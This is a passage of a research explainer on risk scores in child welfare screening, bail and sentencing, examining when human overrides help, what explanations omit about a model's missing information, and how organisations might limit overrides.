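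Even so, Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in the statewide racial gap after courts adopted the score, because judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly. The estimate is imprecise and can't rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. The gap widened in the courts where the score had the most influence. Simulations suggest that it might also have widened slightly if judges had always followed the score, though that result is not robust. Forbidding overrides would therefore not clearly have narrowed the gap.

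Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes similar results from Ho's study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. When the software recommended an alternative to jail, judges declined it more often for Black defendants, whose jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white defendants.

The same judges used their discretion to protect young defendants. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the Virginia score, more than five past incarcerations do, but judges gave people under 23 sentences about 23% shorter than those of older people with similar scores and guidelines sentences. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this to a long-standing view that young people are less to blame for their crimes. Judges can defend that reason openly, regardless of how it affects the accuracy of their predictions, but no comparable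 principle supports longer sentences for Black defendants.

### How outside information can carry bias

The most important information the model lacks at a hotline is the allegation, which exists only because somebody decided to call. About 13.5% of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but half of the reports involve a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and more likely to overlook it if the child was white. They also cite evidence that much of the national difference in reports reflects real differences in risk, for which poverty is a major cause, but this doesn't rule out bias in reporting.

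Biased reporting also affects the score, because earlier reports are among its inputs. Suppose a neighbour reports a Black family for something she would ignore in a white family, and earlier callers did the same. The earlier calls have already raised the score, so a screener who treats the new call as independent confirmation of it counts the same prejudice twice.

Overrides based on a parent's demeanour probably also add to racial disparities. A parent who sounds hostile on the phone may be hiding something or may be afraid of losing a child, and a screener often has only the caller's description. Screeners can usually also learn the child's race from that description or from the linked records. The administrative data behind the Allegheny, Kentucky and Virginia studies don't record demeanour, so they can't show how much it contributes to the gaps.

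A worker also has to hear about a circumstance before she can take it into account, and favourable information tends to reach her when a family has a teacher, lawyer or relative who can speak for it. One of the inputs to Kentucky's risk tool had a similar weakness. Defendants avoided two points on the score only if they had lived in the area for a year and at least five people, reached through the defendant's mobile phone, could confirm the local address. Someone whose friends were at work and missed the call would look riskier than someone whose friends picked up.

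Risk scores may also prompt stereotypes. Stevenson and Doleac describe an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan in which practising judges sentenced people in hypothetical cases. Giving the judges risk information widened the sentencing gap between rich and poor defendants, possibly because it called up negative ideas about poor people. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, the less skilled judges also reported giving more weight to demographic facts such as race.

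### Telling context from stereotype

Treating people with equal scores differently can be fair, because the scores themselves may be unfair. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* found that a machine-learning algorithm recommended release for white defendants in New York City at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same underlying potential for misconduct. The algorithm's training data did not include race. A judge who overrode the algorithm in favor of release more often for Black defendants could have been correcting its mistakes.

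To judge such overrides, a researcher has to examine the fact the model lacked. Suppose screeners often close a report when they learn that a grandmother has moved in to help. The table lists what a researcher might find in the records if screeners noted this fact in every case, including those in which they followed the score.

| Among families with the same score | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
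| The grandmother's presence lowers risk equally in both groups, and screeners give it equal weight | Legitimate context, even if one group benefits more often |
| Her presence lowers risk equally, but screeners give it more weight for white families | A relevant fact that screeners apply unequally |
| Her presence lowers risk, but screeners ask about it more often for white families | A relevant fact that screeners don't hear equally often |
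| Her presence makes no difference to risk | A stereotype or a harmless mistake, depending on whom it favours |

Without such records, researchers must use indirect tests. Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges were responding to real differences in reoffending. They built a second risk score that included race, and compared defendants who had the same scores on both measures. Black defendants' sentences were still about 12% longer. This counts against the idea that judges were merely making accurate generalisations about risk. Judges may still have had better information about individuals, because even the second score predicted reoffending poorly, with an accuracy of 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

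Rittenhouse and colleagues used a method by Baron and colleagues to compare children with the same potential for future maltreatment, measured by whether a child left at home would be removed within six months. Before the AFST, staff were 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points more likely to investigate the Black children. Afterwards, the difference was 6.2 to 7.2 points. The results are ranges because nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated children if staff had closed their reports.

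This is the most direct evidence that some of Allegheny's gap was unjustified, but it depends on removals being a fair measure of danger. If the agency removes Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, a screener's exaggerated suspicion of Black families will look accurate. In Michigan, Baron and colleagues found that reports about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for maltreatment. They attribute at most 19% of that difference to call screeners, so most of it arose at other stages.

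Researchers could avoid relying on the agency's own decisions by running an experiment. They could give screeners files that differ only in the family's race and whether the grandmother is mentioned, with both varied at random. If mentioning her lowered screeners' estimates more for white families, screeners would be applying the same fact unequally. To learn how much weight the fact deserves, researchers would still need to follow real families and measure harm independently of the agency, using a source such as the hospital records in the Colorado trial.

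## What would an explanation have to tell workers about a model's missing information?

A screener who learns that a grandmother has moved in with a family needs to know whether the risk score already takes her into account. The news may justify an override if the score leaves her out, but otherwise the screener should not change the estimate. Most methods of explaining a model's output can't show which is the case, because they describe only the facts the model used.

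### Why common explanations omit outside information

An AI explanation usually shows how a system got a particular output from a particular input, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, put it. A feature attribution does this by dividing the score among the inputs:

score = baseline + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The baseline is the average score, and each c is the contribution of one of the n inputs. The invented figures below apply this to the Allegheny father who was in jail and had no contact with his child.

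| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Average for all families | 15% |
| Father's history with the agency | +20 points |
| Earlier reports about this child | +8 points |
| Child's age | −3 points |
| Score | 40% |

The jail sentence has no line because it isn't an input. The contributions add up to exactly 40% anyway, so the list looks complete.

A screener who knows about the jail sentence can still learn from the table that the score depends heavily on the father. But subtracting his 20 points, which leaves 20%, doesn't give her the risk for families in which the father has this history and no contact with the child. Nobody has estimated that risk, because the records don't show which fathers are in contact. Rerunning the tool without him doesn't give that risk either, because the tool then treats the family as one with no such father on file.

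A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different result. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a rejected applicant that an income above $3,000 would have led to approval. For this family, the explanation might be that two fewer earlier reports would have brought the score below the threshold. It could not mention the father's absence, because it can include only facts that the model uses.

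Confidence figures have a different weakness, because they don't show how much a missing fact could change the score. In the earlier hotline example, a report had a score of 20%, and a call to the child's school would reveal a risk of either 65% or 5%. With data on millions of similar reports, a model could correctly narrow its estimate to perhaps 19.9% to 20.1%, but the call would be just as valuable. A wide range wouldn't help much either, because it wouldn't show the screener whom to phone.

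Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a general version of this point. They define an explanation as anything computed from the model's inputs and its prediction. If R is the best average result anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

R(X, V, score, explanation) = R(X, V, score)

An explanation is computed from information the decision-maker already has, so it can't add new information. It may still help real workers, who have no time to study hundreds of inputs, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as that the father is in jail.

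A description of the model, such as a list of the facts it lacks, can help a worker who knows a relevant fact judge whether the score already reflects it, but it doesn't supply the fact itself.

### What AFST workers knew about the score

When Kawakami and colleagues interviewed the hotline's workers, the AFST had been in use for about five years, but most of the workers knew very little about its inputs. Several remembered being trained to run the tool and read the score, but few could recall anyone explaining what went into it. One screener asked the researchers which facts the tool used, and another compared relying on it to "religious faith".

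Workers tried to work out for themselves what affects the score. Before running the tool, they would "gamble on what this score's gonna be". They discussed surprising scores with colleagues and reran cases with a family member left out. Many of their conclusions were correct, for example that repeat reports and younger children raise the score, but some were wrong.

| What some workers believed | What the AFST did |
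|---|---|
| The allegation has no effect on the score | It had used the category of allegation since 2018 |
| Receiving public assistance raises the score | It had stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
| The more people in the report, the higher the score | More parents and alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |

The screener who thought allegations had no effect then added two new ones to an old truancy case and saw the score rise.

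Such a belief can change a decision. Suppose a family's risk is 10% before anyone considers the allegation, and an allegation in this category doubles the odds. The odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, so a correct score that includes the allegation is 18%. A screener who wrongly thinks the score leaves it out will double the odds again, to 4:9, and estimate a risk of 31%. If the threshold for investigation is 30%, she will investigate a family whose report she should have closed.

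The mistake about public assistance has the opposite effect. A supervisor who thinks a score is high because a family receives benefits may discount the score to be fair, even though the benefits did not directly affect it.

Workers also couldn't tell a fault in the tool from a change in the data. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 when nothing in the case appeared to have changed. Experiences like this led some workers to consider the tool unreliable.

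### The county's reason for withholding detail

Allegheny County published detailed documentation of the AFST online but deliberately gave its own workers very little information about the tool. The designers and administrators worried that workers who understood it would alter its inputs to get the score they wanted.

This concern is reasonable, because screeners choose the category of allegation and enter the people involved, and overriding a score of 18 takes extra work. A misleading entry could also affect the family for years, because the tool uses the categories of past reports when it scores new ones. Saxena and colleagues found that caseworkers changed the inputs of another child welfare tool. However, those caseworkers did so because they saw no other way to regain control over their decisions, and secrecy could make workers feel they have even less control.

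Withholding detail doesn't seem to have prevented the problem in Allegheny. One worker who believed that the allegation category affected the score didn't want "to go super crazy on allegations" if this would raise the score unfairly. Anyone could also learn how an entry affected the score by running the tool twice. Most other inputs came from saved records, which workers could not change much without making the documentation less accurate. Kawakami and colleagues doubt that the county achieved its aim, and found that the lack of information left workers distrustful of the tool and poorly prepared to use it.

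The county could have withheld the model's exact weights and disclosed which facts the model lacks. A worker who knows the weights can work out which entry would lower a score from 18 to 17. Knowing that the score ignores the caller's account doesn't help a worker manipulate it, so a list of missing facts is fairly safe to disclose. The allegation category is harder, because workers need to know that the model uses it to avoid counting it twice, but they can also manipulate it. The county could disclose that the model uses the category and have supervisors compare the chosen category with the written report.

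### What workers wanted to see

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, asked 12 of the hotline's workers about ten ideas for redesigning the AFST. Most workers saw only some of the ideas. The table covers four of the ten.

| Design | Workers who found it at least somewhat helpful |
|---|---|
| Lists of facts the tool did and did not consider | 6 of 8 |
| Facts the worker may not have considered | 6 of 7 |
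| Control over which people and facts the tool uses | 8 of 8 |
| Outcomes of similar past cases | 6 of 9 |

The first design came closest to explaining what information the model lacked. It showed the inputs that most influenced the score alongside facts that a worker might consider but the tool did not. One supervisor said that if the most influential inputs were irrelevant to a particular family, that would be better evidence for an override.

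Workers also wanted the details behind each input. One screener was unimpressed by a line saying that this was the mother's fourth referral, because all four could have been about the same incident.

Workers liked the idea of controlling the inputs because they could leave out dead relatives or a father's distant past. Some wanted supervisors to see both the original and the adjusted score, and one supervisor suggested requiring a written reason. Kawakami and colleagues warn that such a tool would be difficult to build and validate. As with the jailed father, a score that leaves someone out may be inaccurate for the real family.

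Workers had mixed reactions to displays of uncertainty. Several said they would ignore a curve showing a range of possible scores, and another expected it to be confusing. Workers were more receptive to a warning that a case was unusual, especially if information was missing. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems who got a low score because another county had provided the treatment. The workers had to screen the report in anyway. Unlike a curve, a warning that the score omits other counties' records would have explained why it was low.

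Workers disagreed about the comparison with past cases. Some thought it would make decisions more consistent, but one supervisor objected, "It's not this case." Screeners in a project reported by Healthcare IT News also disliked comparing cases, but more than 90% of them found an interface with details of the current case useful. They mainly wanted to know why the model's prediction differed from their intuition.

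There is less evidence about other professions. For *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues interviewed five people who worked on AI for healthcare, but four were designers. The fifth, a doctor and data scientist, said doctors particularly need an explanation when they disagree with the AI. The screeners also wanted explanations in that situation. The TREWS clinicians and Lumilo teachers described earlier had other requests. The clinicians asked for alerts they could check, and the teachers wanted to keep watching their students.

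All this is evidence of what people want, but it doesn't show what improves their decisions. The hotline workers saw sketches rather than working software, and some of the example cases were invented.

### What a useful notice would contain

The mistakes and complaints described above suggest five things that workers need to know about a score.

| Contents | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|
| Which records the model uses and how recent they are | Assuming that the score includes treatment in another county |
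| Which outcome it predicts, and over what period | Treating a two-year risk of removal as the danger tonight |
| Whether it uses the present report or the worker's notes | Counting the allegation twice |
| Which relevant facts nobody records | Assuming that the score allows for this father's absence |
| Which inputs are often wrong | Trusting a score based on another family's records |

The notice for the family with the jailed father might read as follows. The score, the date and the warning about merged records are invented, and the rest is based on descriptions of the AFST published in 2022.

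> The score is 18 out of 20. It predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years and does not measure danger today. It uses this county's hotline, behavioural health and juvenile probation records up to 1 March, but no records from other counties. From today's report, it uses the people you listed and the category you chose (Neglect), but not the caller's account or your notes. The father's records are included. The county does not record whether he sees the child, so the score is an average over fathers who do and fathers who do not. The county sometimes merges the files of people with the same name, so could you please check that these records belong to the right man? Do you know anything else about this family that would not be in the county's records?

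The sentence about the average is meant to discourage unjustified overrides. Without it, a list of the model's gaps could make every case look like an exception. As with the custody disputes, only a fact about the particular family justifies changing the estimate.

Much of this notice would be the same for every family, so workers would probably soon stop reading it, as doctors dismiss routine medication alerts. It may be better to teach the general points in training and limit the notice to lines about the particular family, such as the one about the father. The county would also have to update the notice whenever the model changed. A notice written in early 2018 would have been wrong about allegations and welfare records by the end of that year.

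### Showing how colleagues decided

An organisation could show workers what their colleagues knew instead of describing what the model lacks. Ehsan and colleagues call this social transparency. Workers see the AI's recommendation beside a record of who did what with earlier recommendations, when and why. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) notes that an organisation can add this without necessarily changing the model.

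Colleagues' comments can supply the missing fact itself. They aren't computed from the model's inputs, so the result Guo et al. proved doesn't apply to them. If the jailed father's family had been reported before, an earlier screener's comment might read, "Father in jail since May, no contact, confirmed by grandmother." The next screener would then know what to check.

Ehsan and colleagues tested the idea in interviews with 29 people who used or worked on AI systems. Each played a salesperson setting a price for a client. The AI recommended $100 and listed the inputs it had used. Participants chose a price, then read about three coworkers' earlier decisions and chose again. One coworker mentioned the pandemic, and another, a director, had sold below cost to keep a customer.

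| | Before the colleagues' comments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Average confidence out of 10 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Participants clearly used the comments, but the sale was imaginary, so nobody could check whether the new prices were better. The much smaller spread could mean that participants had learned something relevant about the client or had just copied the director. One participant said that knowing a colleague had made a similar decision "distributes the risk", which is a reason to follow a colleague even if the colleague was wrong.

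Participants foresaw other problems too. Comments could expose private information, which would be especially dangerous in child protection. Busy staff might not write them, and if they did, there could soon be too many to read. The supervisor's objection that a similar case is not this case would also apply to comments about other families.

### Facts that nobody thought to list

Designers can find common gaps by watching workers and studying their past decisions, as Kawakami and colleagues recommend. They would probably learn that screeners often ask whether a parent sees the child. But they would not find every fact that could matter, and they would be unlikely to include a rare event like Meehl's broken leg.

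A longer list may not help workers, because they may not read it and may assume that the model accounts for anything the list omits. Designers could give priority to facts the model lacks that are common and likely to change the decision.

Only the notice's last question, about anything else the worker knows, covers rarer facts. A screener can answer it with something the designers didn't expect, but she must then judge for herself how much that fact should change the estimate.

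## Do people decide better when they are told what the model cannot see?

Telling people what a model cannot see is useful only if they make better decisions as a result. Researchers have mostly tested this by asking people online to guess house prices, a task that needs no training and has a known right answer.

In an early experiment with house prices, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) found that people who could see a model's workings became worse at noticing its errors on unusual cases. Holstein and colleagues cite this result as a sign that explanations can make people rely too much on a model. They instead tested what happens when people learn which facts the model does not have.

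### Reminders about three missing facts

Holstein and colleagues recruited 664 adults in the United States, some of them from Facebook groups for home buyers and property investors. Each person estimated the sale prices of 24 houses in an unnamed town. They saw eight facts about each house and a model's predicted price. The model used only five of the facts, leaving out the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's materials and finish.

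Participants practiced on the first 12 houses, learning the true price after each guess. The results come from the other 12, for which they got no feedback. The missing facts justified a price above the model's for half the houses and below it for the other half, so nobody could do well just by always guessing higher than the model.

One group received no prompt. Before the practice houses, a second group received one message naming the three facts the model lacked. The last group received that message and then saw the three facts highlighted beside every house, with a reminder that the model did not have them.

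The constant reminders changed how people combined the information. Holstein and colleagues tried to predict participants' guesses from only the model's price and the three missing facts. The average squared error was almost half as large for the group with constant reminders. The whole difference came from the 172 participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale. Without reminders, these people tended to rely on their own judgment, and one ignored the model's predictions "especially since they were missing information". With reminders, some described starting from the model's price and adjusting it for the bathrooms and the finish. The measure is fragile, though, because a few wild guesses can greatly increase a squared error, and each group had only about 57 experienced people.

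The other 492 participants gave more weight to the rating of materials and finish when they had constant reminders (0.31 in standardised units, up from 0.22).

None of this clearly improved accuracy. The first row of the table shows how much closer participants came to the true price than the model did. The other rows show the difference, in standardised units, between participants' errors and those of similar people who had no prompt. Negative numbers mean smaller errors.

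| | No prompt | One message | Constant reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average improvement on the model | $17,466 | $15,560 | $20,226 |
| Change in error, everyone | – | +0.017 | −0.030 |
| Change in error, less experienced | – | +0.035 | −0.009 |
| Change in error, more experienced | – | −0.028 | −0.087 |

The only statistically significant change, and only barely so, is the increase of 0.035 among less experienced people who got one message. Based on the dollar figures for the whole sample, that is very roughly $3,500 per house. These participants also generally guessed higher prices, which is a poor response to learning about facts that should lower the price of half the houses. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the message made them trust the model less without teaching them how to use it better. Constant reminders about specific facts seem to have prevented this.

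Participants may have had little to gain from the prompts. Across all three groups, 80% mentioned using at least one of the missing facts, which means many people with no prompt had worked out for themselves that these facts mattered. Seeing eight facts on the screen and the true price after every practice guess made this fairly easy. A call screener uses a score based on hundreds of inputs and rarely learns how a case turned out. A reminder might therefore help her more, but she would also find it harder to notice if she was responding to it badly.

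### Missing facts that the model has already counted

Information that predicts well by itself may add little to a model, which is a problem for anyone who writes such reminders. The type of heating is a good predictor of a house's price by itself, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for the rating of materials and finish. The model's other inputs already reflected most of what the type of heating indicates about price, much as a house's age suggests what kind of heating it has.

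A model's prediction can therefore largely reflect a fact that is missing from its inputs. People who learn that the model lacks this fact may then count it twice. During practice, less experienced participants who had received a prompt tried to use the type of heating, but they stopped after feedback showed that it was of little use. Workers who get no feedback might keep using such facts indefinitely.

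A designer can't easily prevent this. Holstein and colleagues knew how much the heating added because they had the data and deliberately hid it from the model. But if nobody records whether a father sees his child, a designer can't calculate how much of that information the score already reflects.

### A photograph that the model never saw

Everyone in the reminder experiment had the three missing facts, so it could test only the effect of pointing them out. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of having information the model lacked. Its model estimated house prices from the street, the city, the size, and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some participants had only these facts, and others also had a photograph of the house.

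Hemmer and colleagues analysed the answers of 101 people who each estimated the prices of 15 houses, first alone and then after seeing the model's estimate. The houses in their data had an average price of about $703,000, and the model's own estimates were wrong by $163,080 on average.

| Average error | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
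| Participant after seeing the model's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Participants given photographs did significantly better than the model alone, while those without photographs did about as well as the model. This is good evidence that outside information can help a person and a model do better together than either alone.

Participants still missed much of the possible gain. If people with photographs had used their own estimate whenever it was closer than the model's, and only then, their average error would have been $61,970 lower than the model's. They achieved $27,860 of this reduction, or 45%, but lost $12,789 by making other estimates worse than the model's. People without photographs achieved 34% of a smaller possible gain. The photographs therefore gave people more to contribute and also seem to have helped them judge when to contribute it.

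The experiment by Hemmer and colleagues can't show whether telling people what information the model lacks helps them decide better. They told participants that the model had not used photographs, but had no comparison group that saw the photographs without being told this.

### What people's decisions already reflect

Before pointing out a fact, a designer would want to know whether people are already using it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose a way to measure this. Let D be the decisions people have already made, and let V be a further piece of information. R is again the best average result that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. Then

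value added by V = R(D, V) − R(D)

The table applies this to 100 reports from the hotline example, where calls to the school would show that 25 are high-risk (65%) and 75 are low-risk (5%). It gives the total gains at a 30% threshold, counted the same way as boundary regret.

| Screener's decisions | Best result from her decisions alone | Best result with the calls as well | Value added by the calls |
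|---|---|---|---|
| Closes all 100 | 0 | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Investigates 20, including 15 of the high-risk reports | 4.00 | 8.75 | 4.75 |
| Investigates exactly the 25 high-risk reports | 8.75 | 8.75 | 0 |

A high value added means the decisions do not yet reflect the information, while zero means they already reflect it or the information is useless. Boundary regret measures what a person could add to a model's choice. This formula can measure that and also what a model could add to people's choices.

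The formula does not measure how good the decisions are. It gives the same result for someone who investigated exactly the 75 low-risk reports as for someone who investigated exactly the 25 high-risk ones, because anyone who knew about the first person's mistake could correct it by reversing all her decisions.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an existing experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, meaning that software had altered them. Participants judged each video first alone and then after seeing a model's prediction. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the information the researchers had, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgments contained only about 30%, so they failed to use much of the information in the predictions.

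The method can also identify which clues people missed. Using the same data, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the clue that could have improved people's judgments most was a flickering face, which the model already used well. People's judgments reflected whether someone in the video had dark skin more than the model's predictions did. Seeing those predictions barely changed which clues people used.

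### Highlighting what the model knows and people do not

Guo and colleagues (2025) then used the measure to design an explanation. They asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a model's help. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had relabeled two of them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales, so participants could not tell what those two meant.

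One model used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. Guo and colleagues added noise to the first model's inputs so that the two were about equally accurate. The first model's predictions could therefore give people more information that they didn't already have.

Some participants saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw a feature attribution. The rest saw the attribution with highlights on the facts from which the model had learned something people tended to miss when guessing alone. The table shows how much each display reduced people's average percentage error, compared with their guesses alone.

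| Display | Model with all six facts | Model with four facts |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 points | 6.33 points |
| Prediction and feature attribution | 5.88 points | 6.22 points |
| Prediction, feature attribution and highlights | 6.94 points | 5.31 points |

An ordinary feature attribution made almost no difference with either model. The highlights produced a statistically significant improvement of about one point when the model had information that people lacked. With the other model, people who saw highlights did about one point worse than those who saw only the prediction. An organisation would therefore need to know how much its model adds to workers' knowledge before using such highlights, because a wrong guess could do harm.

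The evidence is weak for Guo and colleagues' claim that the model with more to add helped people more overall. Its average gain was 6.24 points, compared with 5.96 for the other model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without highlights, the model with less to add did slightly better.

These highlights show information that the model has and the person does not. A screener who has just spoken to a child's grandmother instead needs to know what information the model lacks.

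### Pointing out what a recommendation missed

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, address this problem for facts that are recorded in writing. They trained a language model to read a document alongside a recommendation and list the findings that the recommendation did not reflect. For example, an image model might estimate from an X-ray that a patient is unlikely to have heart trouble, while the radiologist's written report mentions an enlarged heart.

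The training has four steps:

1. A language model reads many documents, lists the findings that occur in them, and marks which document contains which finding.
2. A statistical model estimates how the outcome depends on the findings and the recommendation together.
3. For each training case, the researchers find the shortest list of findings that most improves on the recommendation, and train the language model to produce it.
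4. Further training rewards the language model for useful findings and gives it nothing for a list with findings that are not in the document.

Guo and colleagues tested the system by simulating recommendations that ignored two conditions, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the system scored 0.67 at finding these conditions in the right patients' reports, compared with 0.42 for the same language model without the training.

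An online experiment then tested whether the findings helped people. The 232 participants judged whether conversations between people and a chatbot were toxic. Each participant saw a recommendation, which in this test was the opinion of one demographic group of human raters. The correct answer was the majority opinion of all the raters. The four conditions differed in what else participants saw.

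| Additional help | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Findings from a method that ignores the recommendation | 48.0% |
| Findings that the recommendation missed | 60.9% |
| Another model's direct prediction of the answer | 48.2% |

Pointing out what the recommendation had missed raised accuracy by 11 points. Direct predictions from a model that in theory had more useful information didn't help. People may find it easier to use a reason they can check against the text than a second opinion that conflicts with the first.

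This is the most encouraging result for the idea of telling people what a recommendation leaves out. But people without help did no better than chance, which left a lot of room for improvement. They were also predicting other people's opinions rather than an event such as maltreatment. And they could read the whole conversation, so the findings only drew their attention to information they already had.

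Two doctors who discussed six heart cases with the researchers mostly agreed with the system's findings, but one noticed that it had left out a patient's history of heart problems. The system is also likely to miss true broken-leg cases, because it discards findings that are too rare in the training data for a reliable estimate.

### Showing facts instead of a prediction

An organisation could avoid some of these difficulties by not giving workers a prediction. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026), an algorithm instead reads the whole file and shows the worker the few facts that matter most in that case. She can check each fact and combine it with what she knows, and she doesn't have to guess which facts a prediction was based on.

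A screener can learn from what such a tool leaves out. If it mentions a child's school attendance only when attendance is poor, a screener who sees nothing about attendance should conclude that it is probably fine. Guo and Spiess call a reader who reasons this way sophisticated. A naive reader considers only the facts on the screen and assumes that everything else is about average for such a family.

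They prove that a tool designed for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones. Finding the best design for sophisticated readers can also take an impractical amount of computation, while designing for naive readers is manageable if the tool is limited to showing a small, fixed number of facts. They therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

Guo and Spiess illustrate the approach with a simulation based on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. A simulated naive reader estimates each home's price and other characteristics from the facts it receives. Errors are scaled so that a reader with no facts has an error of 1.

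| Facts shown | Same facts for every home | Facts chosen for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Ten well-chosen facts led to a smaller error than all 43, because some facts pushed the naive reader's estimate in the wrong direction. However, the algorithm had access to each home's reported value and could choose the facts that would lead the reader towards it. A tool for hotline screeners would have to choose facts before anyone knows whether the child will come to harm. The simulation also had no human participants. Finally, a highlighting tool can show only facts that someone has recorded, so the jailed father's lack of contact with his child would still be missing.

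### Changing decisions and improving them

The experiments with people suggest that changing how people decide is easier than making them more accurate. Constant reminders changed how people used the model's prices but did not detectably improve their estimates. The highlights made estimates better or worse, depending on the model. People clearly improved only when they were given a photograph of the house or findings about the particular conversation. Both provided information about the specific case, which a message that a model lacks certain kinds of facts does not.

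This comparison is rough because the tasks and the room for improvement differed. Another study had a more favourable result for general information about a model. According to Guo and Spiess, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) found that people with private information were less naive about how much weight to give an algorithm's advice when they were shown the algorithm's features.

The house-price experiments also couldn't test whether a notice prompts people to seek missing information, because the researchers supplied that information. Holstein and colleagues put the missing facts on the screen, and Hemmer and colleagues provided the photographs. At a hotline, the only person who knows the decisive fact may be a grandmother whom nobody has phoned. The alerts in Lumilo classrooms helped teachers partly by prompting them to ask a student what was wrong. A notice that the score ignores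 a father's contact with his child might similarly prompt a screener to make a call.

### Admissions officers and two scores

Professionals deciding real cases may respond to a display differently from people guessing prices for a small payment. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10 based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission. They also had recommendation letters and reports from school counsellors, which the model did not use.

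The researchers built two models with the same method but slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. Across all applicants, the scores differed by an average of 1.5 points. For each application, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. They did not know which model it came from or that another score existed, so they saw no sign of the uncertainty mentioned in the paper's title.

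When the scores differed, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw. However, the margin of error allows for an increase of about one percentage point, which would be large given that only about 4% of these applicants were admitted.

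Lee and colleagues also describe the scores as consequential, since applicants with higher scores were admitted more often. But the models were built to predict admission, so that pattern would appear even if the officers had ignored the scores.

If the scores had little influence, one reason may be that they came with no recommendation. The university meant them to help officers decide where to direct their attention, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. In Kentucky, judges who already had risk predictions changed their decisions only when a recommendation was added. A notice about what a score omits can't do much good where the score hardly affects decisions. It could help more where a high score triggers a default, as in Allegheny County.

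The admissions experiment tested professionals, but it varied the score, not what officers knew about its gaps. It also couldn't measure accuracy, because there is no agreed answer about whom a university should admit. A hotline could run a more direct test by adding a notice about what the model cannot see to the scores of randomly chosen families, then comparing later injuries in hospital records, as the Colorado trial did. Counting the phone calls screeners made before deciding could also show whether the notice led them to look for the missing facts or only to trust the score less.

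## How should organisations limit, record and learn from overrides?

Organisations decide who may override a recommendation, how often and with how much paperwork. These rules can stop good overrides as well as bad ones. In the earlier example, a worker overrode 100 recommendations. In 20 cases she had found a real exception, and each override added 0.8 correct decisions on average. In the other 80 she was mistaken, and each override reduced the number of correct decisions by 0.6 on average. The table applies some invented rules to her overrides.

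| Effect of the rule | Real exceptions overridden | Mistaken exceptions overridden | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 | 80 | −32 |
| Stops half of each kind | 10 | 40 | −16 |
| Stops most real exceptions and a quarter of mistaken ones | 5 | 60 | −32 |
| Stops a fifth of real exceptions and nine tenths of mistaken ones | 16 | 8 | +8 |
| Forbids overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

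The rule in the third row cuts overrides by a third without improving decisions, so a falling override rate doesn't show that decisions are getting better.

### Five rules compared

| Rule | Bad overrides it could stop | Good overrides it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free discretion | None | None |
| Required reason | Hunches with no fact behind them | Sound impressions that are hard to describe |
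| Supervisor's approval | Mistakes a colleague can spot, such as double counting | Those based on something only the worker saw or heard |
| Cap on the override rate | The weakest, if workers can tell which those are | Any that come up after the worker reaches the cap |
| Authority based on past record | Those by workers with poor records | Good ones by the same workers, or by new staff |

Free discretion worked well for the Colorado child protection teams and badly for most of the bail judges, so its value depends on the setting.

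Requiring workers to give a reason for an override should favour true broken-leg cases, because "in jail since May, confirmed by the grandmother" is easy to write down and check. But a busy worker may drop a good override to avoid the form, or write something vague to get past it. Federal probation officers' overrides reduced accuracy despite similar checks, although nobody has compared those officers with a similar group without them.

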